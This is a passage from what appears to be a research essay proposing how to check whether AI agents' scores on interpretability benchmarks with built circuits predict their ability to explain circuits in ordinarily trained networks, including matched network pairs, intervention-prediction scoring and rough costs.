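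A proper measurement would need many agents and many matched pairs of networks. For each task, one network would be trained to contain a specified circuit, and a second network of the same size would be trained only on inputs and correct answers. Gupta and colleagues have already trained such pairs for a few InterpBench tasks. The same agents would explain both networks, with the same instructions and graders. If the agents that explain the first network well also explain the second well, scores on built circuits are useful for predicting how well agents explain circuits that ordinary training produced.

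The learned network in each pair has no answer key, so the agent's explanation of it must be scored another way. One option is to have the agent predict the results of interventions it has not run, such as which answers change when two given components are patched at the same time. Researchers could use the answer keys for the built networks to check whether agents that predict well also explain those networks correctly. If they do, that would be some reason to trust the prediction score on the learned networks.

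At the prices Khan and colleagues paid, ten agents could explain all 84 of the benchmark's circuits and 84 learned counterparts for about $700 to $3,000. Training the counterparts and designing fair predictions would take most of the effort.

Small matched networks would still lack much of what makes language models hard to interpret. Each performs only one task and would probably have few backup components, so the comparison would also need learned circuits from language models, preferably unpublished ones that agents could not recall. ARC's *AlgZoo* could supply small learned networks with known tasks, although even ARC has fully explained only the smallest. Researchers could then add backup components, misleading signals and overlapping features to the built networks one at a time, to see which addition brings the agents' ranking closest to their ranking on learned circuits.
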